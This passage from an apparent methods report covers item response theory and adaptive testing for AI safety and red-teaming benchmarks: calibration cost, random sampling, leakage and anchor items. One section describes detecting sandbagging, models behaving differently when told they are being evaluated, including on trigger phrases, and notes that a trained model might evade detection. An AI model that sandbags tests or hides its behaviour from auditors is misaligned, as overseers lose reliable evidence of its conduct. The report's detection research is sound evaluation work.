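The information rule does not use an item's category. If role-play attacks discriminate better than hidden instructions, an adaptive test may consist almost entirely of role-play. It may also give different mixes to different models, which is worse for comparison. Changing the mix alone can reverse a ranking, as in the earlier example of direct and disguised requests.

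Content quotas fix the mix. Han describes three ways to apply them:

- A test script sets the category of each item in advance, such as role-play for the first item and a direct request for the second. The software then chooses the most informative item in that category. A script is easy to write, but it only works properly for a fixed length.
- In constrained adaptive testing, the next item comes from the category that is furthest below its target share. Suppose the targets are 50% direct requests, 30% role-play and 20% hidden instructions, and the first ten items were six, three and one. Hidden instructions are 10 points short, so the next item comes from there. This works for tests of any length.
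- A modified version leaves every category open until it reaches its maximum. This gives the software more items to choose from and makes the order less predictable.

Each quota makes the test somewhat less precise, because the best item overall may be outside the required category. Li and colleagues say that shortened benchmarks need this kind of balancing, but the algorithm they tested has no step for it. Balancing still seems worthwhile for red-teaming, since robustness to one kind of attack only partly predicts robustness to another.

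A quota ensures that a category appears in the test, but not that it is measured precisely. Thirty items split equally over five categories leave six for each. Even if each category had its own scale and all six items matched the model perfectly, the standard error with a standard normal prior would be 0.63. Testers who want a separate score for each category need a longer test or a multidimensional fit.

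### Comparing models that saw different items

If an item's recorded difficulty is wrong, a fixed test distorts every model's estimate in a similar way, so much of the error cancels out when two models are compared. An adaptive test may give that item to only one of them, so the error would affect only that model's estimate.

Small random errors in difficulty do little harm. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits add only about 0.06 to the error of a 29-item estimate. Consistent errors are more serious. Suppose the bank records all its hard attacks as 0.5 logits harder than they are. A robust model gets mostly hard attacks, so it will score nearly 0.5 logits too high. The gap between it and a weak model will then look too large, because the weak model gets mostly easy attacks and will score about right. The recorded difficulties of hard attacks are also the least certain. Fink and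 colleagues cite earlier work in which calibration errors biased ability estimates by 0.3 standard deviations or more, mainly at the extremes.

The recorded parameters may also not fit new models. Li and colleagues calibrated ARC, a set of science questions, on models released before May 2024 and then tested 322 later ones. With a target standard error of 0.1, the average error was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they divided the models at random instead of by date. The parameters were still useful, but a stated standard error of 0.1 was too low for the newer models.

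Adaptive selection is also limited at the top of the difficulty scale. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no panel model answered correctly all receive about the same maximum difficulty. A new model stronger than the whole panel quickly reaches those items, and the software then has no basis for choosing between them. Hofmann and colleagues recommend recalibrating regularly with newer models.

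Giving every model the same ten or so items alongside the adaptive ones is a precaution that adds little testing. Ten items are too few to rank similar models, but they can reveal a serious error, such as when a model with a much higher estimate than another fails most of the shared items that the other resists.

### A wrong score early in the test

One wrong score changes the estimate more in a short test, because there are fewer other responses to outweigh it. If the judge in the worked run had wrongly recorded the first response as a failure, the estimate from the same three items would have been −0.13 instead of 0.45. After 29 matched items, one wrong score changes the estimate by about 0.12.

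A judging error distorts the estimate much more when items have high discrimination. Suppose a model resists an easy first item with a difficulty of 0, then resists ten of 20 items with a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1. The table shows the model's MAP estimate if the judge scores the first response correctly and if the judge flags it by mistake.

| Discrimination of the first item | First response scored correctly | First response wrongly flagged |
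|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.69 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 1.14 |

With the sharp item, one false alarm still lowers the estimate by more than half a logit after 20 more responses. The 2PL formula gives a model at θ = 2 only a 0.25% chance of failing that item. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe replies, a recorded failure is about eight times as likely to be a false alarm as a real failure, but it still counts as strong evidence in the update. A misfitting item, such as one that exploits a weakness only one developer's models share, has the same effect.

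An early error in an adaptive test leads the software to choose easier items, which give less information about a robust model and slow the recovery of its score. Rulison and Loken (2009), in *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, found that early mistakes by high-ability students can cause the test to underestimate their ability considerably, even with 45 items. *Guess Again* (2011), from GMAC, the organisation behind the GMAT, is more reassuring about the opening questions. It used data from a live adaptive test to simulate strings of correct guesses, and found that their effect on the score depended on the length and position of the string, the section of the exam and the test-taker's ability. Both findings may be right, since the first concerns mistakes that lower a score and the second concerns guesses that raise one.

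Testers can reduce the risk by saving sharp items for later and by having a person read any reply whose score was very improbable under the current estimate. The software can easily flag these replies because it already calculates the probability of each result.

Adaptive selection avoids some bad items. On MMLU, Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions per 100-item adaptive test, compared with 0.75 in a random one. Mislabelled MMLU questions tend to have low discrimination, so the software rarely picks them. This protection may be weaker for attacks. A harmless prompt mislabelled as harmful can discriminate sharply between cautious and less cautious models, which would make the information rule more likely to select it.

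### When a different kind of test is better

Adaptive tests are poorly suited to estimating failure rates. The software chooses attacks that the model has about an even chance of resisting, so with a well-stocked bank, both strong and weak models fail roughly half of them. Testers can use the formula to predict the result on the whole bank, but this can be less accurate than using a random sample. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, ATLAS used 70 items to predict the percentage correct, with an average error of 3.9 points. The average error was 2.6 points for a random sample of 100 items, and would probably have been about 3.1 for a random sample of 70. A broad screen is better for finding the failure rate in each category.

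A fixed test is also better for a public leaderboard, because outsiders may want to inspect the items and repeat the test. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend adaptive selection when efficiency and accurate ranking matter most, and a fixed subset when testers want a simple method that lets them compare models directly.

Adaptive tests are also slow to run, because the software can't choose an item until the judge has scored the previous one. In Li and colleagues' main experiments, choosing all the items for one model took only 9 to 76 seconds on average. But if each attack and its scoring take a minute, 40 items take 40 minutes in sequence, compared with about one minute if the tester runs them all at once. If people score the replies, each item could take a day. Multistage testing is a compromise in which the tester gives the model a block of perhaps ten items at once, updates the estimate,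 and then chooses the next block.

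## How much testing does a bank save, and when does it repay its cost?

On some benchmarks, an adaptive test from a calibrated bank can rank models almost the same way as the full benchmark with less than 1% of its items. But a random sample is also short and needs no calibration. Whether a bank is worth calibrating therefore depends mainly on whether testers would otherwise run the full set or a random sample.

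### Short tests on six safety benchmarks

For each of six benchmarks, Spagliardi and colleagues held out ten models at random and calibrated the items on the rest. They simulated an adaptive test for each held-out model from its existing responses, then compared the ten models' ranking on the adaptive test with their ranking on the full benchmark. They did this 70 to 100 times per benchmark, with a new random split each time.

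The table shows how many adaptive items it took to reach a rank agreement of 0.90. SafetyBench contains multiple-choice questions about safety. WMDP contains biology questions whose answers could help someone make a weapon, so a wrong answer counts as safe.

| Benchmark | Items | Adaptive items needed for 0.90 | Rank agreement of a random test of that length | Approximate length at which random sampling caught up |
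|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.74 | 38 |
| Anthropic's red-team dialogues | 1,000 | 51 | 0.79 | 260 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 | 9 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | 0.97 (at 3,000) | 68 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 | 63 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 | 234 |

On AIR-Bench, adaptive testing saves at most 32 responses per model compared with random sampling, because it used six items and a random test of 38 items already reached 0.93. The study's figure of a 99.9% saving compares those six items with 5,694.

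A rank agreement of 0.90 is also less demanding than it sounds. If a short test swapped the first and second of ten models, the third and fourth, and so on down the list, the rank agreement would still be 0.94.

Adaptive testing failed most clearly on SafetyBench. It started ahead, with a rank agreement of about 0.71 at 19 items against 0.46 for random sampling. But random sampling reached 0.90 at about 556 items, while adaptive testing had reached only 0.82 at 3,000 items, where the researchers stopped.

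The choice of items must have caused this, not the scoring, because random items scored with the same 2PL estimates reached 0.97. A fixed test of 3,000 informative items also reached only 0.82, but the version that takes items equally from four difficulty levels reached 0.91. The most informative items may therefore have measured something narrower than the whole benchmark. The calibration was probably poor as well, since each fit had only 19 models for more than 11,000 items.

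### Predicting where adaptive testing will help

Spagliardi and colleagues propose a quick check to run before building adaptive tests. It uses the coefficient of variation of the items' discriminations:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation / mean

A high value means that a few items discriminate far better than the rest, so a rule that finds them should do much better than random selection. When the value is low, most items are about equally useful, and selecting at random loses little.

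The values were 0.97 for WMDP, 0.93 for SafetyBench, 0.92 for AIR-Bench, 0.69 for Anthropic's dialogues, 0.61 for HarmBench and 0.46 for SimpleSafetyTests. AIR-Bench fits the prediction well, but SimpleSafetyTests had the lowest value and the second-largest advantage for adaptive testing at the lengths in the table. HarmBench had a moderate value and no advantage. SafetyBench had a high value, but its advantage disappeared after a few dozen items.

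Spagliardi and colleagues call the check a rule of thumb. HarmBench is probably easy to shorten because its models differ widely, though they suggest it is because the models vary little. Any reasonable set of items can easily rank models that differ widely, and closed models did far better than open ones in HarmBench results from the same leaderboard. The check ignores how far apart the models are, and it relies on estimated discriminations, which can vary a lot by chance when the panel is small. With six benchmarks and three exceptions, it is a weak guide to whether calibration will be worthwhile.

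### Results from a larger panel

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a harder comparison. They divided their models at random 20 times, calibrating the items on three-quarters and testing on the rest. For each short test, they drew 100 random tests of the same length, with the same number of items from each benchmark. They used the same method to predict the full score from the short test and from the random tests.

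Their main measure was the root mean squared error (RMSE) of those predictions, the typical size of an error with extra weight on large errors. The table shows the results for three fixed tests of 25 informative items, one for each factor they had found in the eight benchmarks.

| Test | Error, informative items | Error, random items | Rank agreement, informative | Rank agreement, random | Random items needed for equal error |
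|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 44 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 34 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 27 |

The last column is a rough conversion that assumes the error of a test with randomly chosen items is inversely proportional to the square root of its length. On that assumption, choosing the items carefully saved about 19 responses per model on refusal strictness but only two on contextual harm.

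Adaptive tests did better at very short lengths. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptive items gave 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. Their rank agreement was 0.92 to 0.94. By the same conversion, ten adaptive items were equivalent to 15 to 23 random ones. At 25 items, the reduction in error had shrunk to 4% to 21%. By 50 items, random sampling matched or beat adaptive testing on five of the eight benchmarks.

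The advantage lasted longer when scores were averaged across all eight benchmarks, with OR-Bench-Hard reversed to match the direction of the others. A random test needed about 55 items to match the error of 25 adaptive ones, and 75 to 100 to match their rank agreement of 0.92. Beyond 100 items, the two methods were about equal. The square-root conversion gives 41 random items instead of 55, so it may also understate the savings in the table.

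Random sampling probably catches up with adaptive testing for two reasons. First, an adaptive test uses the most discriminating items early and then has to use less discriminating ones. Second, it estimates the full score indirectly, through θ, so any mismatch between the formula and the model's real behaviour leaves an error that extra items may not remove. A random sample estimates the average directly and gets steadily closer to it as items are added. Health-ORSC, for example, has 200 items, so a random test of 50 covers a quarter of the benchmark.

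### Do adaptive tests need a third to a half as many items?

Stanford AIMS Lab's estimate that adaptive tests need a third to a half as many items roughly holds for short tests on real safety benchmarks, when they are compared with random samples. On the average of eight benchmarks, 25 adaptive items replaced 55 random ones, or 45% as many. For ranking, they replaced 75 to 100, which is slightly better than the estimate. On the three individual benchmarks where adaptive testing did well, it needed 43% to 67% as many items as random sampling.

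The claim fails for longer tests, where the saving often disappears. It also seems to overstate the saving over a well-chosen fixed test. At the lengths where Spagliardi and colleagues' adaptive tests reached 0.90, a fixed test chosen by the marginal information rule reached between 0.85 and 0.90 on the same five benchmarks. On AIR-Bench, the fixed test was slightly ahead at 38 items.

Truong and colleagues report a larger saving, with adaptive tests needing 53% fewer questions than random ones on average, and up to 86% fewer. These figures come from 200 simulated test-takers whose answers followed the Rasch model exactly. Real language models' answers don't fit it exactly, so the figures show what adaptive testing could save if the calibration were perfect.

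One of their results is hard to reconcile with the Rasch model. They report that 31 adaptive questions gave a reliability of 95%, where reliability is one minus the ratio of the error variance to the variance of the estimates. Thirty-one Rasch questions supply at most 7.75 units of information. Because the abilities were drawn from a standard normal distribution, that gives a reliability of about 89%, and 95% would take at least 76 questions. It is believable that adaptive testing saves questions, but the size of the savings needs to be confirmed on real models.

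### Why random samples are hard to beat

Studies of general benchmarks have reached similar conclusions with many more models. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) used results from 366 to 470 models on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They asked how far apart two models' scores on the full benchmark must be before a short test ranks them correctly at least 80% of the time.

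No method of choosing ten items could consistently rank two models 3.5 percentage points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With 25 items, about half of the comparisons among models with about 8 billion weights were unreliable. Separating models with similar scores often took around 250 items, and by then choosing items at random worked about as well as the more deliberate methods. For models two points apart, no ten-item test identified the better model more than 65% of the time, while a test of 500 random items did so more than 90% of the time.

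The study used fixed tests, so it doesn't rule out a longer-lasting advantage for adaptive ones. Still, its results are another reason not to rely on high rank agreement when comparing two similar models.

Random sampling has a weakness of its own, which Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, analyse. A random sample is usually accurate but occasionally contains too many easy or too many hard items. Since models tend to succeed and fail on the same items, an easy sample raises all their scores together. For a large group of models, the typical size of this shared shift is:

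shift = σ × √ρ × √((N − k) / (k(N − 1)))

Here N is the number of items in the full benchmark, k is the number in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of one model's item scores, and ρ is the average correlation between two models' results. Suppose N is 1,000, ρ is 0.3, and models pass about 80% of items, which makes σ 0.4. The shift is then about 4.3 percentage points for a sample of 25 and 2.1 points for a sample of 100, however many models are tested.

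The shift does little harm to a ranking, because it affects every model that takes the same sample. It matters more when the score itself is important, as when a developer has promised to keep the attack success rate below 5%. Calibration can correct the error, because a tester who knows how difficult the sampled items are can tell that the sample was easy.

Ling and colleagues propose a much cheaper remedy, called BestRand. The tester runs a few inexpensive models on a pool of items, draws many random samples from the pool, and keeps the sample on which those models' average scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. Across 70 benchmarks, BestRand had a lower average error than plain random sampling, by 16% for text, 11% for multimodal tests and 12% for agents. tinyBenchmarks, a fixed selection method that uses item response theory, had slightly larger average errors than random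 sampling in all three groups.

BestRand would take 15,765 responses with three inexpensive models and a pool of 5,255 items. Calibrating on 192 models takes 64 times as many. BestRand is a better starting point than item response theory for testers who only want a shorter version of an existing benchmark.

### When calibration pays for itself

Calibrating N items on M models takes M × N responses. If the bank then saves a certain number of responses on each later model, the number of later models needed to repay the calibration is:

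break-even = (M × N) / (responses saved per later model)

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated their bank on up to 1,008,960 responses, from 192 models and 5,255 items. The table compares the bank with three alternatives. The first row uses their three fixed tests, which have 75 items in total, and the other rows use a 25-item adaptive test that estimates the eight-benchmark average.

| Alternative | Responses per model without the bank | Responses per model with the bank | Saved | Later models needed |
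|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set of items | 5,255 | 75 | 5,180 | 195 |
| Random sample with the same error | 55 | 25 | 30 | about 34,000 |
| Random sample with the same rank agreement | 75 to 100 | 25 | 50 to 75 | about 13,000 to 20,000 |

The first break-even point is close to 192, the size of the panel. The break-even point is close to the panel size for any bank with very short tests, because each later model saves nearly N responses and N cancels out of the formula. A bank with a panel of 50 models therefore breaks even after about 50 more, provided that the alternative is to run every item.

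When the alternative is random sampling, a laboratory could almost never recover the cost of this bank through shorter tests alone. A laboratory that tested 50 versions of its models a week would reach the first break-even point in four weeks and the second in about 13 years, and many of the items would need recalibration or replacement long before then.

The second figure may be somewhat too high. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues predicted full scores from random tests with the same method they used for adaptive tests, and that method relied on full results from the calibration models. A plain average of random items might need more than 55 items. But even if it needed 100, the bank would have to test more than 13,000 models to break even.

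### What makes a bank cheaper or more valuable

Spagliardi and colleagues argue that item response theory suits evaluations that people repeat often and that are expensive to run, such as those with human judges. Repetition clearly helps. Expense has a less obvious effect, because it usually raises the cost of calibration as well. If each response costs ten times as much, the bank saves ten times as much per model but also costs ten times as much to build, so the break-even number stays the same. To change it, panel responses have to be cheaper than later ones:

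break-even = (M × N × cost of a panel response) / (responses saved × cost of a later response)

If a panel response costs a hundredth as much as a later one, the break-even point against random sampling falls from about 34,000 models to 336. Testers could reach that cost ratio by calibrating with small, inexpensive models, or by using an automated judge for the panel and human judges for later tests. But small models may fail nearly all the hard attacks, which leaves those items poorly calibrated, and an automated judge's mistakes would distort the recorded difficulties.

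The number of items also affects how many models a bank must test before it saves as many runs as its calibration took. Suppose a bank has 100 long tasks for AI agents. Calibrating it on 20 models takes 2,000 runs. If an adaptive test then uses 20 tasks where a random sample would need 40, the bank saves 20 runs per model and breaks even after 100 more models. Those 20 runs could also save a lot of time if each takes hours. But 20 models are too few to estimate discriminations well, and a bank of only 100 tasks may not have enough at the right difficulty, so the assumed saving is optimistic.

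Short multiple-choice items cost very little to run, with or without adaptive testing. Spagliardi and colleagues spent about $100 to run SafetyBench and WMDP on 29 models, which took about 369,000 responses, or less than 0.03 cents per response. At that price, running 5,255 such items on a new model would cost about $1.40, and the 30 responses that an adaptive test saves over a random one would be worth less than a cent. Long replies and language-model judges cost more, but before building a bank, it is worth checking whether running every item is already cheap enough.

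Calibration takes little extra computing when the panel's responses already exist. Spagliardi and colleagues took the responses for four of their six benchmarks from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Fitting the items and choosing the short tests for all six took one to two hours on ordinary processors. A leaderboard that runs every item on every model already has the responses it needs for calibration, so any later reduction in testing is a net saving.

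Shorter tests may also let developers test more often. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest using them to compare training methods, follow a model during training, and detect changes after fine-tuning or a new system prompt. Truong and colleagues give an example of this kind of monitoring, estimating the robustness of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on AIR-Bench at 0.79 (version 0301), 0.99 (0613), 0.02 (1106) and −0.63 (0125). They date the last version to January 2023, but OpenAI released it in January 2024, so over successive releases the model became slightly more robust and then much less so.

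### Uses that random sampling can't replace

Calibrated difficulties can also show that a model's responses are suspicious. Suppose a model resists most of the hard attacks in a test but fails many easy ones. Its attack success rate may look normal, but the pattern is improbable under the 2PL formula. A person-fit statistic measures this by comparing the log-likelihood of the observed responses, l, with its expected value at the model's estimated robustness:

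l_z = (l − expected l) / (standard deviation of l)

A large negative value means the pattern is unusual. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this to look for sandbagging, in which a model behaves differently when it detects a test. They used a system prompt to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction applied to every item, and in others it applied only to the model's weakest category or to prompts containing a trigger phrase.

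With the threshold set to flag 10% of genuine models by mistake, the statistic detected 90% of the runs that targeted one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It detected only 35% of the runs in which the model was more cautious everywhere, because their responses looked like those of a more robust model. Comparing a 40-item estimate with the model's earlier robustness detected 84% of these cautious runs. The two checks together detected 94% to 97% of each kind of run.

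These results, from about 30 runs of each kind, are promising. However, the models were following a simple instruction, and a model trained to hide its behaviour could be much harder to catch. With a false alarm rate of 10%, an auditor who checks 100 honest models will also have to investigate about ten of them.

A third check compares a model's individual responses with those stored earlier. It correctly matched 13 of 14 distinct models when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected new responses through 16 hosted services. One service's results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, compared with 2.0% in an ordinary repeat, so the model behind it had probably changed. This check needs stored responses but no calibration, so an organisation could run it without building a full bank.

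The person-fit check and comparisons between models that faced different attacks both need calibrated items. An organisation that needs either has a better reason to build a bank than one that only wants to save 30 responses per model.

### Reducing the first cost

Organisations could split the work of calibration by sharing responses. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* that evaluators should publish the result for every item, because a benchmark's average score can't show which items are faulty or no longer useful. Their repository, OpenEval, contains more than 225,000 items from 64 datasets and more than 8 million responses.

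That works out to about 36 responses per item, which is enough to estimate difficulty roughly but not to estimate discrimination reliably. The number of models also ranges from dozens to thousands across datasets, so some items have far better data than others.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that developers may train on published items, but argue that openness helps researchers detect this. A public bank of attacks would also give anyone access to working attacks. A compromise would be to publish the responses under item numbers and keep the prompts private. Outsiders could then check the calibration, although they couldn't run the test.

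Testers also need not give every item to every model. Truong and colleagues' data had many missing responses, which they left out of the likelihood. If each of 5,255 items went to 50 models instead of 192, calibration would take about 263,000 responses instead of about a million. The estimates would be less precise, and the groups of items would need to share enough models to stay on one scale.

Predicting difficulty from an item's text could further reduce the number of responses needed to calibrate a bank. Truong and colleagues built such a predictor from 217,268 questions and used it in their question generator. A language model, Llama-3-8B, converted each question and a short description of its dataset into a list of 4,096 numbers. They fitted a linear formula that turns those numbers into a difficulty, choosing its weights to make the observed responses as probable as possible. With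 the formula, they could add a question to the bank without collecting new responses.

Predicted difficulties explained the models' responses about as well as ordinary Rasch calibration, which had an average AUC of 0.83 on hidden responses, and gave similar estimates of ability. But an adaptive test uses far fewer items, so errors in individual difficulties cancel out less. The method also predicts only difficulty, while much of the advantage of adaptive testing comes from knowing which items discriminate best.

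A rough calculation suggests that moderate random errors in predicted difficulty would be tolerable. Suppose the predictions are typically wrong by one logit and every item has a true discrimination of 1. The errors would weaken the relationship between robustness and results about as much as lowering discrimination to 0.83. A test that needed 45 matched items for a standard error of 0.3 would then need about 66. Calibrating 1,000 new items on 50 models would avoid those 21 extra items per test, but it would take 50,000 responses, and it would take about 2,400 tests to save that many.

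A longer test can't make up for consistent errors in predicted difficulty, such as underestimating the difficulty of every attack written as fiction. In educational testing, the Center for Assessment (2026), a US advisory organisation, concludes that AI predictions can supplement students' responses but not replace them, because the predictions' accuracy is still limited. A sensible plan for red-teaming would be to predict the difficulty of all new items and calibrate a random sample from each category to check the predictions for bias.

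### Adoption

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has shown interest in the method. It lists the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues among its research, and two of the four authors work there. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend that leading AI companies and evaluators adopt item response theory, but they don't report that the institute runs its own calibrated bank.

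Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released their calibration, short tests and audit tools for all eight benchmarks, so another evaluator can check whether the savings hold for its own models without first paying for a million responses. However, the released items are existing benchmark prompts and can't replace a bank built around the attacks that most concern that evaluator.

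## How long can the same items be reused?

A calibrated attack can be reused as long as its recorded difficulty and discrimination still describe how new models respond to it. Stanford AIMS Lab expects testers to reuse a bank without recalibrating it. But in a discussion question, the lab acknowledges that attack banks lose value as developers train models to resist them, and asks readers for a remedy modelled on educational test security.

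Recorded parameters can become misleading because developers may train their models against the known attacks, the items may leak into training data by accident, or new models may be so much more robust than the reference panel that the bank has no items hard enough to test them. Attacks probably become outdated faster than ordinary exam questions, because developers fix known vulnerabilities on purpose.

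### Training against known attacks

If training makes a model more robust in general, its θ rises and the bank measures the improvement correctly. The trouble comes when the model learns to resist the stored attacks but not similar new ones. Suppose every item has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty equal to the model's true robustness, so the model should resist half of them. If the developer has trained it to resist a share f of the items every time, the estimate is too high by:

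error = ln((1 + f) / (1 − f))

Training on a tenth of the items adds 0.2 logits, on a quarter 0.5, and on half 1.1. A longer test from the same bank doesn't reduce this error, and the standard error doesn't reflect it.

*SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak attacks and defences, notes that an attack that once worked may fail on newer versions of the same model family. The failure alone doesn't show whether the newer model is more robust or has only learned to resist that attack. To find out, testers can write new items of the same kind, calibrate them on other models, and check whether the newer model is equally robust on the old and new items.

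### Items in the training data

Published prompts can also end up in training data accidentally. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models, classifiers that screen requests before they reach a chatbot. One of them, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts, though Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

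Either leakage or greater difficulty could explain the drop. Many of the new prompts disguise a harmful request as business or research, which may make the harm more difficult to detect whether or not a model has seen the public collections. Calibrating both sets on models that had seen neither would show how much of the drop to expect from difficulty alone.

Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key provide a neater check for memorisation. A model that has memorised the key will repeat its mistakes, while a model that works out its own answers usually won't. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they had detected, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers had trained it on 40 million pairs of answers from public sources. Land and Bikel can't tell whether the benchmark had leaked into that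 data or the developers had tuned the model too closely to it. Most attacks have no answer key, so this check is mainly useful for multiple-choice safety tests.

### Limiting exposure

An item's exposure is the share of tests in which it appears. *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) explains that examiners limit exposure because, if an adaptive test keeps choosing the same few items, people can memorise and share them, and others can then score well without the ability being tested.

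Sympson and Hetter proposed the classic method of exposure control in 1985. The tester sets a maximum exposure, such as 20%, and simulates many tests to see how often the software would choose each item. An item that it would choose in 80% of tests gets a 25% chance of appearing each time it is chosen. Otherwise, the software moves on to the next most informative item. Because other items then appear more often, the tester repeats the simulation and adjusts the chances until no item exceeds the limit. Each substitution slightly reduces precision. *S2A3* (2026) instead combines exposure control with Thompson sampling, which picks the best option for a randomly drawn plausible value rather than for the best estimate.

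Li and colleagues report average exposure rates below 12% on all their benchmarks, but a few items could still be used much more often than the average. Their software chooses among the five most informative items, so if every test starts from the same estimate, each of those five will be the first item in about a fifth of all tests.

Exposure limits suit exams because each student remembers only some of the questions. But a company that hosts a language model can log every prompt it receives, so a single test may expose an item to all of that company's later models. For a bank of attacks, the number of companies that have received an item probably matters more than the number of tests that have used it. Testers who run open-weight models on their own computers reveal nothing to the developers, but calibrating on commercial services sends every item to every company on the panel before the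 bank is used to test any new model.

### Keeping some items private

Testers can detect leakage by publishing part of a bank and keeping the rest secret. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) describe a bank of 820 reasoning problems, 615 public and 205 private. They calibrated all the problems together, then estimated each model's ability separately from each part, keeping the item parameters fixed. A model that had trained on the public problems should score higher on those than on the private ones.

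None of the 47 model configurations that Patel and colleagues reported showed that pattern. The team had kept all 820 problems secret until then, so no model could have trained on them, and this was a test of the method rather than of the models. Without any leakage, the median difference between the two estimates was about 0.13 logits, and 5% of the differences were above about 0.45.

Patel and colleagues plan to review any model whose two estimates differ by more than twice the standard error of the difference. That threshold looks too low. Most of their models have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.05 on the full bank. If precision depends only on the number of problems, the standard error of the difference is about 0.06 and the threshold is about 0.12, and roughly half of these uncontaminated models would exceed it. A threshold of 0.45 would cause far fewer false alarms but would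 miss a lot of leakage. In the simple bank of attacks described above, a developer could train on about a fifth of the public items before the two estimates differed by 0.45.

The private part also needs protection during testing. Patel and colleagues restrict access to it, publish only aggregate results on it, and use model providers whose agreements rule out training on the data. Because access is restricted, outsiders can't inspect the private items for mistakes.

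Keeping items secret also can't prevent them from becoming too easy as models improve. Patel and colleagues cite a study of 60 benchmarks by Akhtar and colleagues, which found that nearly half were saturated, meaning they no longer separated the best models. The study also found that keeping test sets private gave no protection against saturation.

### Finding and retiring items that have changed

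A parameter-drift check compares an item's recorded difficulty with a new estimate from recent models. If models have become more robust in general, they will resist most attacks more often, and that isn't drift. The tester therefore estimates the recent models' robustness from other items first, and checks whether this item is easier or harder for them than its recorded difficulty predicts:

z = (new difficulty − old difficulty) / √(SE of new² + SE of old²)

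Under the same simple assumptions as the earlier calibration table, the standard error of an item's difficulty is about 0.16 logits with the 192 models in the original panel and 0.31 with 50 recent models. The difficulty would have to change by about 0.7 logits to reach two standard errors of the difference. In a bank of 1,000 items, about 50 would pass that threshold by chance, so a tester might prefer a cut-off of 3.3 standard errors, or about 1.15 logits. This check can find items that have changed a lot, but it needs many new models and will usually miss small changes.

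Scoring rules can go out of date as well. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) compared the stored answers to time-sensitive questions with current facts and gave TruthfulQA a drift score of 36.88%. A model can lose marks for a correct answer if the stored one is outdated. Scoring rules for attacks can become outdated when a provider changes its policy and allows a request it used to forbid. Testers can rescore stored replies under the new rule, but they then need to recalibrate the item.

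Patel and colleagues plan to retire a public item if there is credible evidence that models have memorised it, and to recalibrate the remaining items. They give each release of the bank a version number so readers can tell which items and parameters produced a score. A retired attack can still show whether an old vulnerability has returned, as long as it doesn't count towards θ.

The earlier break-even figures leave out the responses needed to keep replacing retired items. For example, replacing a fifth of a 1,000-item bank each year would take 10,000 responses from a panel of 50 models.

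### Joining new items to the old scale

New items need difficulties on the same scale as the old ones. Suppose a tester gives a new attack to 40 recent models, and ten resist it. If the tester calibrated it separately, setting the models' average robustness to zero and the attack's discrimination to 1, its difficulty would be about ln(30/10), or 1.1. But if the old items show that all 40 models have a robustness of 1.5 on the original scale, the attack's difficulty on that scale is 2.6.

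The old items in this example are anchor items. The tester holds their parameters fixed, uses them to estimate the models' robustness, and then fits the new items' parameters to the same models' responses.

If the anchors have leaked, the error passes to the new items. Suppose leakage makes the 40 models look 0.5 logits more robust than they are. The new attack will then get a difficulty of 3.1 instead of 2.6. A later model tested on attacks calibrated this way will look 0.5 logits too robust, even if it has never seen the anchors. Private items are therefore the best candidates for anchors.

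Anchors also need stable difficulties. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. A bank's maintainers could do the same across generations of models. Some items will look stable by luck, so it would be safer to choose anchors with one group of models and check them with another.

Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (*Growing Pains*, 2026) tested anchor linking on general benchmarks, using a multidimensional 2PL model. After calibrating a first dataset, they grouped its items by their parameters and kept the most representative item in each group as an anchor. For each dataset they added, they estimated the new items' parameters while holding those of all earlier anchors fixed, then chose more anchors from the new items. A new model had to answer only the anchors.

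The experiments covered six datasets with 395 models and 57 MMLU subjects with 428 models. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predicted scores were typically within two or three percentage points of the full scores, and the error stayed stable as more datasets were added. The table compares the method's rank agreement with that of two alternatives, recalibrating everything each time and taking a plain average on random questions.

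| Benchmarks | Anchors per dataset | Fixed anchors | Recalibrating everything | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six datasets | 25 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Six datasets | 100 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Six datasets | 200 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| MMLU subjects | 10 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| MMLU subjects | 25 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| MMLU subjects | 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

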